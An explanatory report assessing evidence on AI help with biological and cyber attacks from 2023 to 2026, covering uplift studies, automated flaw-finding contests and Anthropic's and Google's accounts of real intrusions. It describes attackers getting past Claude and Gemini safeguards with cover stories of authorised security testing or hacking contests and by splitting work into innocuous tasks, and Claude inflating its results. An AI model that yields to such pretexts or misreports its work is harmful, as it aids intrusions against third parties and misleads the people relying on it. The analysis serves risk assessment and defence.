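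Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological and practical scores (the square root of their product), which penalises a plan that fails on either. A plan with a 9 for biology and a 1 for practicality scores 3, although the ordinary average would be 5.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
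|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64 percent of the time. No plan reached 7, the lowest score that counted as satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the chatbots of summer 2023 could not usefully help plan a biological attack.

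With only 12 teams, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The scores in the table imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better. A benefit would have had to be about 1.4 points for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. But even a gain of 0.8 points would have raised the average plan's score only from 3.5 to 4.3, which is still a bad plan. The study is therefore better evidence that none of the plans was good than that the chatbots had no effect.

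Mouton and colleagues also cautioned that the participants may have been poor stand-ins for real attackers, and that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. Model A refused to answer many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. Part of the null result may therefore reflect the model's safeguards rather than gaps in its knowledge.

The results of three extra teams suggest the same conclusion, though three teams are too few to prove anything. Two teams with chatbots but little knowledge of biology or AI produced the worst and third-worst of all 15 plans. A team skilled at getting round safeguards produced the best, which scored 5.24. However, fewer judges scored that plan, and its score did not go through the final round of discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. The team's success on the biological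 side came mainly from reading academic papers carefully.

OpenAI published a larger study the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students. Each participant worked alone on five tasks, one for each stage from choosing a threat to releasing it. A randomly assigned half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts given GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Graders who did not know which participants had used the model scored the answers from 1 to 10.

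GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students. It raised completeness, a measure of how much of the necessary detail an answer contained, by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. Participants did not finish faster with the model or find the tasks easier. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it.

The experts may have gained more because people need training to make use of a chatbot's answers, which would be reassuring about novices. But the difference may also come from the models they used. The students, unlike the experts, had the ordinary GPT-4, and some spent a good deal of time trying to get round its refusals. The study cannot separate the two explanations because expertise and the type of model changed together.

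None of the gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely they are to find a difference by luck. With 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each comparison when there are many. It added in a footnote that if it had looked only at total accuracy, and so had not needed the correction, the difference would have been significant. OpenAI's summary was that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

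The correction is standard in science, where a false discovery wastes other people's time. But it also makes a safety test more likely to miss a real danger, which, as OpenAI pointed out, may do far more harm than a false alarm. OpenAI also acknowledged that a study with 100 participants could detect only very large effects.

Average scores can hide the effect that matters most. Suppose a model raised the share of people able to write a workable plan from 2 to 6 percent. In a trial with 25 people in each group, the expected number of successes would be 0.5 without the model and 1.5 with it. No statistical test could tell these groups apart, even though the number of capable attackers would have tripled. Very few people want to commit mass murder, so the danger depends much more on how the model affects unusual individuals than on how it affects the average participant.

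Neither study tested laboratory work, where a chatbot's help might prove useless or matter more than expected. OpenAI found that a quick internet search already turned up step-by-step methods for dangerous work, and took the rarity of bioterrorism as a sign that something other than a lack of information was holding people back. Mouton and colleagues reported that 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over 50 years used a biological weapon, about 1 in 5,800, and that at least half of those 36 killed nobody.

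Casagrande and Gryphon Scientific were involved again. He co-wrote OpenAI's study, and the firm wrote and graded the tasks. Here the overlap makes the result somewhat more credible, because Casagrande had publicly expressed concern about these models, yet the test he helped run found only a mild effect.

Later models soon made both results out of date. In early 2025, Anthropic found in a small controlled study that its newest model gave novices some uplift, although the best plan still contained mistakes that would have made it fail. That June, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some of its upcoming models to reach the high-risk level for biology under its own policy.

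### The evidence on hacking

Early assessments of cyberattack could compare AI models with the specialised software hackers already had for many of the tasks. Outside security experts tested GPT-4 for OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023). The model could draft realistic fake messages if the user already knew about the target, and it could explain some vulnerabilities. But it was no better than existing tools at exploiting vulnerabilities or moving through a network, and it was worse at finding new vulnerabilities. It also often invented facts and could process only a limited amount of text at once.

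Experts ran this test without a controlled trial, so it did not measure how much GPT-4 might help a beginner who could not use the existing tools. Its results on the model's own ability were discouraging for attackers. Those results are now badly out of date, since models released in April 2026 completed an entire simulated attack on a corporate network.

In January 2024 the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had access to classified material, published a forecast for the next two years. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* said that AI would "almost certainly" increase the number of cyberattacks and make them more harmful. It also said that attackers of every kind, from states to petty criminals, were already using AI to some degree.

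The NCSC expected AI to help attackers unevenly. Unskilled criminals would gain most in deceiving people, because AI could write convincing messages without the spelling mistakes that often reveal a fraud. All attackers would get better at researching targets and identifying valuable data to steal. AI would help much less with moving through a network after a break-in, and would not help unskilled attackers do this. Developing exploits would still rely on human expertise. The NCSC thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025, and that only groups with money, expertise and good data would manage them.

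The NCSC assumed in its forecast that AI would have no significant breakthrough. It also described uplift in words such as "minimal" and "moderate", without numbers, which makes the forecast hard to score afterwards. The NCSC expected well-resourced groups to lead, which fits the Chinese state-sponsored operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Its emphasis on attackers training AI on their own data looks less accurate, because the group behind that operation used a commercial model. In a later assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC expects tools for AI-assisted break-ins to spread to a wider range of states and other groups.

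Three months after the first forecast, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) showed that an AI agent could already exploit some real vulnerabilities by itself. A one-day vulnerability is publicly known but not yet repaired on a particular system. The researchers reproduced 15 known flaws in isolated copies of real software, to avoid harming anyone, and gave the agent the public description of each flaw.

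The agent was a 91-line program that let GPT-4 use a web browser, a command line and a few other tools. It exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, or 87 percent. Nine other models, eight of them open-weight, exploited none. Two widely used vulnerability scanners also failed, although several of the flaws were of a type they could not check.

A flaw counted toward the 87 percent if the agent exploited it at least once in five tries. On a single try, the agent succeeded 40 percent of the time. The higher figure is still relevant to real attacks, because an attacker can often try again at little cost. Each try cost $3.52 on average, so a successful exploit cost about $8.80. Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would take half an hour and charge $25 for the same work.

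However, the researchers had told the agent what was wrong with the software. Without those descriptions, it correctly identified 5 of the 15 flaws but exploited only one of them, or 7 percent of the total. The agent could also search the web, so it may sometimes have found published instructions, but the paper does not show how often.

The objection is right about zero-days, which have no published descriptions, but it is weaker against the threat that Fang and colleagues studied. Real attackers can also read public descriptions, and many organisations are slow to install patches. The NCSC had already warned that the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on unpatched systems was getting shorter. An agent that turns descriptions into working exploits for a few dollars makes slow patching more dangerous, even if it never finds a new flaw.

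Tests without such hints gave a much lower estimate of what AI could do. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI tried a newer model on 172 tasks from hacking contests, in which players break into deliberately flawed systems to find a hidden piece of text. With ten attempts at each task, the model solved 19 percent of the high-school-level tasks, none at university level and 1 percent at professional level. It often started sensibly but could not change its approach when the first idea failed.

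AI systems nevertheless improved within the year. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published in January, cites a different set of contest tasks on which the success rate rose from 10 percent for a model from March 2024 to 17.5 percent for one from June 2024. Researchers also used Google's AI system Big Sleep to find a previously unknown, exploitable flaw, which was then repaired, and teams competed in the semifinal of DARPA's contest for AI that finds and repairs flaws. But the report rated AI's success at automating whole attacks on networks as low to moderate, because an attacker has to explore an unfamiliar system and keep changing plans.

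### What a careful reader could have concluded by the end of 2024

On biology, readers could be fairly confident that the chatbots of mid-2023 did not turn people with internet access into competent planners of a biological attack. They could not be as confident about the models available in December 2024, because both controlled studies had tested models that were then about eighteen months old. Neither study tested whether a chatbot could guide someone through laboratory work. MITRE (2024), a US non-profit research organisation, argued in October that a lack of practical knowledge, materials and equipment would hinder most people who tried to use AI for a biological attack. These obstacles made an attack by a novice unlikely in the near future, but they gave less reassurance about trained biologists, who already had some of what novices lacked and who had gained the most from GPT-4 in OpenAI's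 study.

The case for worrying about biology therefore rested on how bad an attack could be and how quickly models were improving. These are legitimate reasons, but there was no published proof that AI had already made such an attack easier.

On cyberattack, the same reader had evidence that criminals and states were already misusing AI, mostly to deceive people and to work faster. An agent could also cheaply exploit flaws that someone had described to it. The reader could reasonably have expected more fraud and less time to install patches. Tests gave little sign that a model could soon carry out a major attack on its own, and no one had shown that AI was close to causing damage on the scale that Anthropic's policy called a catastrophe.

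The reader would also have had reason to expect that a sudden improvement in hacking would probably be detected within weeks of a model's release, while a similar improvement in biology could go unmeasured for much longer. A tester could run a new model through the same hacking tasks for a few dollars a try. OpenAI's biological study had required 100 participants, criminal background checks and confidentiality agreements, and repeating it would teach another group of people about biological weapons.

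## AI finds software flaws and runs intrusions, 2024 to 2025

In early 2024 an AI agent could exploit many software flaws when given descriptions of them, but it could rarely find and exploit one by itself. By the end of 2025 AI systems had found more than 20 unknown flaws in real software, and Anthropic had caught attackers using Claude to do most of the work of breaking into organisations. Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI models; the exception is a public contest whose organisers published detailed results.

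### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA launched the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023, giving teams two years to build systems that could find and repair software flaws without human help. Finalists had to publish their systems for anyone to use. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the code of all seven finalists' systems and the contest's own records. Some of these researchers had competed and others had helped run the contest, so they knew the systems well but were not neutral.

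The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. They based most of the flaws on old ones but wrote them afresh, so that the AI models could not have seen the answers in training. Some tasks covered a whole program, while others covered only a recent change to one, as a company might check each update before accepting it.

Suppose an AI system had to find a flaw in a program that sets aside space for a 20-character name but never checks the name's length. A very long name spills into neighbouring memory, and the program crashes.

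All the finalists searched for such flaws with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until something breaks. Fuzzing works badly on programs that accept only a strict format, because they immediately reject nearly every randomly altered input. Most teams therefore also had language models read the code, pick out suspicious places and write inputs that the program would accept.

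Next, the system had to prove the flaw by submitting an input that made the program fail. In the example, this would be a file containing a very long name. The organisers could run the program on that file and confirm the crash, which filtered out false alarms.

An AI agent looked for the cause of the flaw and changed the code to fix it, perhaps by adding a check on the length of the name. The system then rebuilt the program and ran the crashing file again. Most systems also ran the program's own tests to see whether the rest still worked. If any of these steps failed, the agent tried again. A patch earned three to six points and a proof only one or two, because a patch saves developers more work.

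Of the 42 teams that entered DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven reached the final. Systems in the semifinal found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, in programs that included the Linux kernel (DARPA, 2024). In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney, who managed the contest for DARPA, wrote that 59 flaws had been planted in that round. Carney reported that systems in the August 2025 final found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43. An editor's note to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) corrects the number planted in the final from 70 to 63.

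| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

The percentages are shares of all the planted flaws. Of the flaws that the finalists' systems found, they patched 80 percent.

The improvement was large, but the two rounds used different flaws and different rules. In the semifinal, for instance, a system got credit for a patch only if that same system had also proved that the flaw existed. The totals also combine the work of all the systems in each round. Team Atlanta's system, which won the $4 million first prize, failed on every challenge from one Java project in which other systems found flaws.

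To see how much AI contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, without a language model, on the same 63 flaws, and it found 34. The finalists found 22 that this fuzzing had missed, and the researchers attributed most of that advantage to language models. For 15 of those 22, the organisers had told the systems which code had just changed. AI therefore added a good deal, but mostly when it had a hint about where to look, as with the agent that Fang and colleagues tested. Attackers often have the same hint, because open-source projects publish their changes.

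The patches were less dependable than the proofs. Zhang and colleagues also gave the flaws to two simpler AI agents and had experts review every patch that passed the automatic checks. The experts rejected 38 percent of one agent's patches and 46 percent of the other's. In the invented example, an agent might stop the crash by cutting every name off after ten characters. The patch would pass if no test used a long name, but the program would lose data. The two highest-scoring finalists did better; about 16 and 21 percent of their patches were wrong.

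DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per completed task. Carney counted a proof, a patch, an assessment of a bug report and a bundle linking such items as separate tasks, so finding and repairing one flaw could cost more than that. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models in the final, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found, planted and real. A single good system would have cost less, since seven teams were hunting for the same flaws. Neither average includes the cost of the two years the teams spent building their systems.

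The 18 real flaws are the strongest result because nobody planted them for the systems to find. Six were in programs written in C, an older language that much basic software still uses, and 12 were in Java programs. The systems patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws, according to CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*. Zhang and colleagues later put the totals at 25 real flaws in ten projects, with 12 patched.

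### From finding a flaw to attacking with it

The contest measured an ability that attackers need for only one part of an attack. A crash shows that a flaw exists, but to get into a computer, an attacker has to control what the program does when it fails, and modern systems have protections that make this difficult. The contest involved no live network, no staff watching for intruders and nothing to steal. It also supplied each program's complete code, which an attacker can get for open-source software but usually not for a company's internal systems.

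But the lack of working exploits reflects the contest's rules and does not show that AI could not produce them. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, recounts that automated systems in a similar DARPA contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, exploited flaws as well as finding and patching them, though only in simplified programs on an artificial computer design. Zhang and colleagues warned that people could adapt the new systems to generate exploits.

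A small team can now build such a system. One of the smallest teams in the final used AI to write more than 90 percent of its code and came fourth.

Defenders gain most from these tools if they search first and install the patches quickly. If a hospital's software supplier finds a flaw and the hospital installs the patch, an attacker who later runs the same AI system won't find that flaw. But an attacker needs only one flaw, and even the seven systems together left 20 of the 63 planted flaws unpatched.

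Writing the patch is often the quickest part of fixing a flaw. At the contest's final, Jim O'Neill, the deputy US health secretary, said that patching a vulnerability took 491 days on average in health care, compared with 60 to 90 days in most other industries. A patch written in 45 minutes does little to protect a hospital that then takes a year to install it, and an attacker can use the delay to study the published patch and work out what was wrong. The contest therefore supports the 2023 hope that AI would help defenders, but only those who can act on the flaws it finds.

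### Big Sleep

Google had meanwhile been testing AI on software already in use. Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown software flaws, built an agent called Big Sleep. Google Project Zero (2024) announced the agent's first real find, a flaw in a development version of SQLite, a widely used database program. Big Sleep found the flaw in October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached users.

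The researchers showed Big Sleep recent changes to the code and asked whether similar problems remained elsewhere, as many human researchers do, rather than asking it to search the whole program. The agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model, read the relevant code, tried an idea that failed and changed its test. It then made the program crash and wrote an accurate explanation. Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-4o often got stuck when its first idea failed.

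SQLite's existing tests had missed the flaw, partly because nobody had set them up to cover that part of the program. The researchers then fuzzed the program themselves for 150 hours of processor time without finding the flaw. Even so, they thought a fuzzer built specifically for SQLite would probably find flaws at least as well as Big Sleep. The result showed that a language model could find a real flaw that other methods had missed, but it did not yet show that the model was better than those methods.

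The next month Google (2024) described a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. A language model had helped set up the fuzzing that found the flaw, but it did not find the flaw by reading the code.

Google made a stronger claim in July 2025, when Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, said that Big Sleep had found a critical flaw in SQLite known only to attackers, who were about to use it. In *A summer of security*, Walker (2025) called this probably the first time that an AI agent had directly stopped the use of a flaw in a real attack. Google's threat researchers had supplied information that pointed the agent towards the flaw, but the company refused to give details of how they did this, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*.

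If Walker's account is right, the case supports both sides of the argument about who benefits. The agent prevented an attack, but only after attackers had found the flaw, and Google might not have looked there without a warning from its threat researchers.

### The data extortion case of August 2025

The people using AI to find flaws had so far wanted to repair them. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* described a criminal who had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. According to the report, the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

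The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files instead of locking them as ransomware does. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic wrote in a shorter account that some exceeded $500,000.

Claude worked on nearly every stage. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems and picked out the weak ones. Once the criminal had access, Claude helped to collect passwords, move through networks and disguise malicious programs as ordinary software. It also did work that would normally need someone with business sense, going through victims' financial records to decide how much to demand and drafting ransom notes that mentioned the regulations each victim might have broken.

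Anthropic concluded that a single person could now have the impact of a whole criminal team. This is a plausible judgement, but nobody knows how many organisations the same criminal would have attacked with older tools. Research on biological misuse in 2023 also lacked a comparison with what people could do using older tools.

The criminal was probably not a beginner. Claude worked from a file of preferred methods that the criminal had written, along with a cover story about authorised security testing. The case is therefore better evidence that AI helps capable attackers than that it turns novices into attackers.

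Anthropic described a clearer example of a novice in the same report. Someone with only basic coding skills had used Claude to write ransomware and was selling it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. This person apparently could not build or repair the essential parts of the program without help. AI help to one novice can reach many other people because software costs almost nothing to copy.

The sums were small next to the harms policymakers had in mind. If all 17 victims had paid $500,000 each, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1 percent of the billion-dollar threshold in California's SB 53. A dollar figure does, however, understate the harm to patients whose medical records were stolen.

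### GTG-1002, phase by phase

Anthropic attributed the spying operation of September 2025 to a group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but Anthropic confirmed only "a handful of successful intrusions". It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and warning those affected.

The attackers had built software that broke each operation into small tasks, passed them to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results. Anthropic divided the campaign into six phases.

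| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and told Claude a cover story |
| Scouting | Mapped the targets' systems, several targets at a time | Very little |
| Breaking in | Looked for flaws, wrote exploits and tested them | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and tried them on other systems | Approved access to the most sensitive systems |
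| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value to a spy | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Wrote up the stolen passwords and the progress made | Apparently passed their access to other teams |

To get past Claude's safeguards, the attackers claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Each small task looked legitimate by itself because real testers do the same things. The criminal in the extortion case had used much the same story. A model has no easy way to check whose network it is working on. Anthropic caught the group only later, through the pattern of its activity.

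Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. It based the estimate on the speed, number and pattern of requests but did not publish the calculation. Two examples in its report are consistent with the figure. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours taking data from a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes on review. People supplied at most a seventh of the total time in each example, taking the longest human time and the shortest time for Claude.

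Time is a poor measure of who was in charge, though. The estimate leaves out the work of building the software that directed Claude, and it doesn't measure the importance of the decisions that people kept for themselves. A manager who spends ten minutes approving a building that takes others months to construct has done little of the work but still decided whether it was built.

Claude also claimed successes it had not had, giving the attackers passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important secrets. People therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is smaller for passwords, which attackers can test quickly, than for supposed secrets, which they may take much longer to recognize as worthless. The AI Cyber Challenge had already shown that automatic checks can remove many false reports when success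 is easy to verify.

The attackers' success is hard to judge. If "a handful" means four or five, they got into about one target in seven. But no comparable figure exists for similar groups working without AI, and a spy may need only one or two good targets to make a campaign worthwhile.

The campaign did go beyond the NCSC's two-year forecast of January 2024, which expected that mainly people would write exploits and move through networks. If Anthropic's account is accurate, Claude was doing both within that period, under human supervision.

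### The dispute over Anthropic's account

Security specialists objected almost at once that they could not check Anthropic's account. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that reports on cyberattacks usually include indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the internet address of an attacker's server or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Anthropic published no such indicators. One security consultant quoted by The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

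Part of the answer is that Anthropic warned affected organisations and shared information with the authorities, so the people most at risk may have received details that the public did not. The attackers also relied mainly on common open-source tools, which leave fewer distinctive traces than custom software. But Anthropic did not name those tools or any victim, and it could presumably have published something about the attackers' servers. The security firm Volexity had released such indicators a month earlier in a report on another group, which it believed was using AI and which others linked to China.

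The campaign also has an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers and their methods. The entry is based on what Anthropic published, so it is not independent confirmation.

Anthropic also hurt its credibility by misreporting the speed of the attack. It first wrote that Claude had sent thousands of requests per second at the peak, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in all, "often multiple per second". The corrected rate is still far faster than a person could manage by hand, so the conclusion still holds, but the original figure was too high by a factor of hundreds or more.

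The attribution to China also rests on Anthropic's word. The company expressed "high confidence" in the attribution but published no evidence for it. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reported that independent agencies had not confirmed the link and that a Chinese embassy spokesperson had called it "unfounded speculation". Others asked why Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when China had good ones of its own.

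OpenAI and Volexity had each reported that groups with suspected links to China were using AI in their operations, which makes the attribution more plausible but does not confirm it. The attackers' resources matter more than their nationality for judging what AI can do. If they were a well-funded state group, the case is little evidence of what an ordinary criminal could achieve, but otherwise the ability had already spread further than Anthropic thought.

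Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic did have something to gain, since it argued in its report that defenders should make more use of AI. Meta had released some of the best-known open-weight models and had an interest in keeping them unregulated. The accusation also fits this case badly, because the attackers had used a closed model and Anthropic was admitting that they had got past its safeguards.

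Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported disagreement among academics over how new the operation was. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, thought the individual attacks "trivial" but found it worrying that AI had coordinated them largely by itself. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90 percent figure and thought existing automation could achieve similar savings. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details believable, including the false results and the low number of successes, but suspected exaggeration. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported that Anthropic itself and outside experts said effective attacks of this kind still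 needed skilled people.

Mitrokotsa agreed with Anthropic that AI had mapped networks, written exploits and collected passwords while people supervised the critical decisions. The remaining dispute is over whether to call that autonomy. Mitrokotsa's comparison with older automation is fair for scanning a network, which hackers have automated for decades. It is less convincing for writing an exploit to suit a particular flaw or judging which stolen documents a spy would want, because a fixed script cannot easily do either.

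The basic account is therefore believable and fits what other companies were seeing, but the exact share of work done by AI and the link to the Chinese state are less certain. Ajao pointed out that even a less autonomous version of the attack would be a cause for concern, which is the most important point for policy. If AI did only half the work, the same number of skilled people could still attack about twice as many targets.

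### What Google saw in the same months

Eight days before Anthropic announced the GTG-1002 campaign, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a survey of attackers' use of AI. It covers many more groups, and its findings are less dramatic. State-sponsored hackers from China, Iran and North Korea were using Google's Gemini model at every stage of their operations, but mostly as a helper, asking it to explain unfamiliar systems, write convincing messages and solve programming problems. Google thought one suspected Chinese group had gained more in productivity than in new abilities.

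Google also found malicious programs that queried a language model while running. A Russian government-backed group had used one against Ukraine to collect documents and details about victims' computers. Google had not seen malware query a language model in a live operation before. The program sent its requests to an open-weight model on a commercial hosting service, probably with stolen access keys. Another program prompted Gemini to rewrite its code to avoid detection, but it was still under development and could not yet break into anything. Google described this kind of malware as "still nascent".

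Attackers gave Gemini the same sort of cover story as they gave Claude. When Gemini refused to help a user from a group linked to China, the user claimed to be taking part in a hacking contest and got useful answers. Google pointed out that the same questions would have been harmless from a real contestant.

Using a company's model also exposed attackers to discovery. An Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained its control server's address and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the group's activities. Anthropic likewise found both of its 2025 cases by monitoring its own service. An attacker running an open-weight model on a private computer would leave no such record with the developer. The known cases therefore probably overstate the share of AI attacks that involve closed models and understate the total number of AI attacks.

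Google's and Anthropic's findings are compatible. Each company could see mainly how people misused its own products, and Google described common misuse, while Anthropic picked out the most advanced case it knew of. Google Threat Intelligence Group's follow-up, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), reported that attackers in the last three months of 2025 were still using AI mainly to save time on scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malware.

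GTG-1002 was unusual for 2025, but little about it would be hard to copy. The group put its effort into connecting Claude to tools that anyone can download, and Anthropic expected less experienced attackers to follow. Those attackers would also have better models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

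## Biological tests and precautionary safeguards, 2025 to early 2026

In 2025 Anthropic (in May) and OpenAI (in July) applied their strongest misuse safeguards to biology, even though attackers were already using Claude that year to break into real organisations. Both companies acted because their tests could no longer rule out that their models could help a novice make a biological weapon, though neither had shown that they could.

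### Why Anthropic activated ASL-3

A model reaches the ASL-3 threshold for weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic must apply the stronger safeguards to any model that reaches this threshold, and to any model that it has not yet found to be far enough below it.

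Most of the company's tests were what it calls rule-out evaluations, in which a bad result shows that a model is below the threshold. A good result leaves the question open, because a model that passes may still be far below the threshold. Rule-in evaluations, which would show that a model has crossed it, usually need trials with people and are much harder to run.

Claude Opus 4 did too well in testing for Anthropic to rule out that it could significantly help someone acquire a biological weapon. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring one. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic's analysis had put the acceptable limit at 2.8 times and the point of significant extra danger at 5 times. The result was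 within the limit, but Anthropic thought it too close to be reassuring. With groups this small, the true figure could easily have been above 2.8. Every participant still made at least one critical mistake.

Other results were also mixed. In two tests of whether an AI agent could work through the steps of acquiring a virus, the model scored 83 and 72 percent, counting several attempts at each. Anthropic treated a score above 80 percent as a sign that a model had crossed the threshold. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte found that the model substantially increased the risk at some stages but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

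The decision did not depend only on these results. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, after testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company chose to protect its next top model partly to practise before the safeguards became essential. The activation is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it might seem. Anthropic also kept the option of switching the safeguards off if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

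The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read each request and each answer in real time. They block a narrow range of harmful content and do not aim to hide single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic was concerned about the long series of exchanges that a weapon-maker would need, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, and offered rewards to people who found them. Vetted researchers could apply for exemptions from the classifiers. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

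The threshold covers four kinds of weapon, but biology received most of the attention. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic ran no tests of its own on chemical weapons because it gave priority to biology. It left nuclear testing to a US government agency.

### OpenAI's "High" classification

In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and carry out tasks for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product rated "High" for biological risk. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models had come close to the threshold, and it reasoned that a series of small improvements could take a model past it without any single release seeming to require action.

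The agent did worse than the typical specialist at correcting faulty laboratory instructions, but it did better than four out of five biologists with doctorates on a multiple-choice test of obscure practical knowledge. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience, but warned that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back months and cost thousands of dollars.

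OpenAI rated the same model below "High" for cyberattack. In a test on a copy of a small online shop's network, the agent could not reach the data it was supposed to steal, even with hints. Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework had a threshold for both dangers, so the different ratings came from the evidence and not from a rule that favoured biology. But the kind of evidence also differed, because OpenAI could watch the model fail at a cyberattack, whereas in biology it could only see how well the model answered questions and completed tasks on a computer.

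Seeing a model fail a test is not completely reassuring either. Two months later, attackers used Claude, a rival model, to do most of the work in real intrusions, with the help of software they had built around it. OpenAI had warned that its results were a lower bound because such software could improve a model's performance.

OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5 in August, again without definitive evidence. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the approach in *Risky Business* as essential for dealing with new technology.

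### What the written tests measure

The best-known biological test of this period is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its questions are about solving problems that come up in laboratory work with viruses, and they are meant to be impossible to answer by searching the internet. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of later tests by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3 percent and Claude Mythos Preview 57.4 percent.

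"Twice as good as the experts" describes the score accurately but exaggerates the difference in knowledge. In the version that Anthropic used, each question has several statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for selecting all the correct ones and no incorrect ones. Suppose each question had five statements and an expert judged each correctly 74 percent of the time. The expert would get the whole question right only 22 percent of the time (0.74⁵). To score 48 percent, a model would need to judge about 86 percent of the statements correctly, which is better than the expert's 74 percent but not twice as good.

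The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a newer model's results, accordingly describes the VCT as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. OpenAI's experience with a separate set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio suggests the same caution. People averaged 40 percent, and GPT-4o scored higher, although OpenAI never rated it "High" for biology.

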